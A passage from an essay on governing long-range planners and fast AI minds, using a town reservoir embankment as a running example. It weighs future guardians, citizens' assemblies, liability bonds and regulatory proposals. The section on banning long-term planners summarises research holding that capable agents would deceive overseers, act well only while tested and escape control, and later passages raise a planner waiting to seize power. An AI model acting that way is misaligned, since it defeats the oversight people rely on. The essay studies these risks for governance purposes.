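Averchenkova and colleagues take these cases as evidence that powerful guardians provoke opposition. The Israeli case fits well. The Hungarian case is weaker evidence, because the same reform also ended the minorities commissioner's independence, and the government was removing checks on its power more generally. Lack of time to show results may have mattered as much as power. The independent Hungarian office lasted about four years, and one person Averchenkova and colleagues interviewed said the Welsh commissioner's impact took at least eight to become measurable.

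At the reservoir, a guardian on the Welsh model could make the council explain in public why it wanted to abandon the embankment. If that cut the risk of abandonment from 2% to 1% per term, the embankment would only just be worth building. But a guardian who relied on the planner for every forecast would add little.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Its members don't have to win re-election, so they can support a plan whose benefits come long after the next election. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* reports that about 2,000 people have served on ten panels organised by European Union institutions.

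Governments decide what to do with the recommendations of citizens' assemblies. An Irish assembly recommended legalising abortion, and voters approved the change by about two to one in a 2018 referendum. France's climate convention made 149 proposals in 2020, and the government dropped or weakened many of them, although President Macron had promised to pass them on unfiltered.

A random group can also reach the wrong answer by chance. If 60% of the town would support the embankment after hearing the evidence, an assembly of 100 has a 97% chance of producing a majority for it. If only 52% would, the chance is about 62%, so close decisions should go to the whole town. The fast mind would also have decades of its own time between monthly meetings to work out what might persuade those 100 people.

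*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies can help even when an emergency leaves no time to hold one. They can set limits beforehand on what officials may do, and review afterwards whether the officials acted legitimately. At the reservoir, an assembly could set the limit on emergency releases of water beforehand and hear the planner's report afterwards.

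### Liability and bonds

A company that built a faulty embankment might close long before anyone found the fault, but the planner could still be there to pay. Suppose the planner deposits $9.2 million today and loses the money if a fault in the embankment lets a flood through. At 2% interest, the deposit grows to about $500 million in 200 years. Someone who discounts at 2% would count the loss of that sum as $9.2 million today, but the planner would count it as $490 million.

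The embankment has only an 18% chance of facing the great flood within those 200 years. Even so, the planner's expected loss from building badly would be about $89 million, while it could save at most $8 million, the entire cost of construction. If there were also a 1% yearly risk of some government raiding the deposit, the expected loss would fall to about $12 million, which is still more than the planner could save.

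Holding the planner of an embankment to account two centuries from now would require a court that can tell a bad embankment from an unusually large flood. The town would have to keep the original specifications and reliable records of the river.

### The proposal to ban long-term planners

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, *Science*, 2024) proposed that nobody should build such a planner. The paper was about "long-term planning agents", AI systems that pursue a goal over a long period and plan much better than people. A sufficiently capable agent would have reason to deceive people and escape their control, because they might interrupt it or change its goal.

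Testing would probably not reveal this. A capable agent might recognise a test and behave well until it was over, while testing it in the real world would risk giving it the opportunity the testers feared. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, describes this dilemma. Cohen and colleagues therefore wanted governments to ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planners and to control the resources needed to make them.

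The proposal would rule out the long-range planner, but the town could still look far ahead. A program can model a thousand years of floods without having any goal of its own for the town. The engineers could use its forecasts to write the plan themselves.

Lawmakers have mostly regulated AI models by size instead. The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and gives its developer extra duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and that the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026, for example by recalling a model. The accompanying code lists loss of control among the risks that need particular attention, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy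 Analysis* (2025). So the law now covers the danger that worried Cohen and colleagues, but it doesn't limit how far ahead an AI system may plan.

Training size is a poor measure of how far ahead an agent can plan. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) points out that much of an agent's ability to plan comes from calculation it does while running, which a threshold on training size doesn't measure. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human approval. Regulators would start with short sequences and allow longer ones as experience showed that slightly shorter ones were safe.

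This limit would suit the fast mind better than the long-range planner. If the fast mind took one action per subjective minute, a limit of 1,000 actions would stop it after each calendar minute of work. If a person then took ten minutes to check that work, the mind would spend 91% of its time waiting. A planner that took one important action a year, such as buying a field or raising a dam, wouldn't reach the limit for a thousand years.

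### Who should set the pace

By 2026, much of the argument was about how fast companies should develop AI. On 12 September, Amodei called for slower improvement in the most advanced models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, who head those companies, agreed within hours. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that this agreement can't stop the AI race, because the American and Chinese governments each fear that the other would take advantage of a pause.

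Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game based on a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter left waiting for the stag gets nothing. With two hunters, each should stay if they are more than 75% sure that the other will. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting even if they are certain that the other will cooperate.

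If Landemore is right, the rivals mainly need a way to verify that everyone has slowed down, and a witness they all believe. Inspectors who are brought in by the AI companies and judge by the companies' own safety limits can't be that witness for a rival government. Landemore proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to set the pace. Some groundwork for one exists. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a global assembly that was then being set up, with climate as its first subject.

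The argument works only if each government values a shared slowdown (the stag) more than a lead (the hare). A government that expected a lead to bring lasting control over its rivals might value the hare at 10, and then no witness could persuade it to wait for the stag. The assembly also could not enforce its decision, though it might make defiance more embarrassing.

In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), Karen Kornbluh, a former US diplomat, calls for national legislatures to act more quickly. She argues that Congress can no longer pass vague laws and leave the details to independent agencies, partly because the Supreme Court has let the president dismiss most of their heads. She wants Congress to write specific duties and deadlines into the law. If an agency missed a deadline, a default rule would take effect automatically. Citizens could sue to enforce the rules, and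 developers would be liable for the harm they caused.

The default rule is the most useful of these ideas for dealing with a faster mind, because those who want to avoid regulation no longer benefit from delay. But the deadlines are still long. One plan Kornbluh describes would give agencies six months to publish safety standards, which is 500 years for the fast mind. Kornbluh also lists proposals in Congress to require an off switch for powerful models and to ban AI systems from repeatedly improving themselves. None of these proposals, as Kornbluh describes them, would restrict planning horizons.

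Others argue that democracies don't have to choose between speed and deliberation. *The 30-Day problem*, by Lorna Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, starts from a January 2026 Pentagon order to put the latest AI models into use within 30 days of release. Enow suggests that elected representatives set broad limits in advance and let experts make quick decisions within them, subject to audit. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes AI tools that sorted contributions from over 100,000 people before the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, far more than any assembly could hear.

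Both suggestions can save time without giving up deliberation. But advance limits work only as long as events resemble what people expected when they set them, and a fast mind has plenty of time to find exceptions. AI summaries let officials hear more people, but the officials then depend on the AI. To check a summary, they would need to read a random sample of the original contributions.

### Whether a wise planner deserves more trust than voters

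All these designs assume that voters should have the last word, which some people would dispute. The philosopher Jason Brennan argued in 2016 that political power should depend partly on competence. American voters have rewarded disaster relief and ignored prevention that saved far more, so a planner that understood floods and cared about everyone's descendants might well govern better. On this view, letting each generation interfere with a thousand-year plan would give control to people less able to carry it out.

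The people the planner ruled would struggle to find out whether it was wise. Someone who lives for 80 years has less than an 8% chance of seeing the great flood test the embankment. If the planner is wrong, and such floods come once in 10,000 years instead of once in 1,000, the embankment would save $50,000 a year and cost $200,000. If the town began by considering the two rates equally likely, it would need about 3,300 years without a great flood before the evidence favoured the once-in-10,000-years rate by 20 to 1.

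Towns could learn faster by pooling their experience. With a thousand towns on separate rivers, the same evidence would take just over three years to collect. People could therefore come to trust planners on problems that occur in many places, such as where to build embankments. Pooling wouldn't help them judge a plan to redesign the world's climate or rewrite the only constitution they have. Accurate forecasts also wouldn't show whether a planner was only waiting for a chance to seize power.

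A patient planner also loses little by asking permission. Waiting four years for the next election would reduce the value of the long-range planner's plan by 0.04% and carry a 0.4% chance that the flood came first. If the voters refused, it could spend another term answering their objections, which would add no more than the same loss and risk again. Delay would do much more harm if it closed off an option for good, for instance if someone was about to build houses on the only suitable land. The town could then buy the land and leave the decision about the embankment to the next council.
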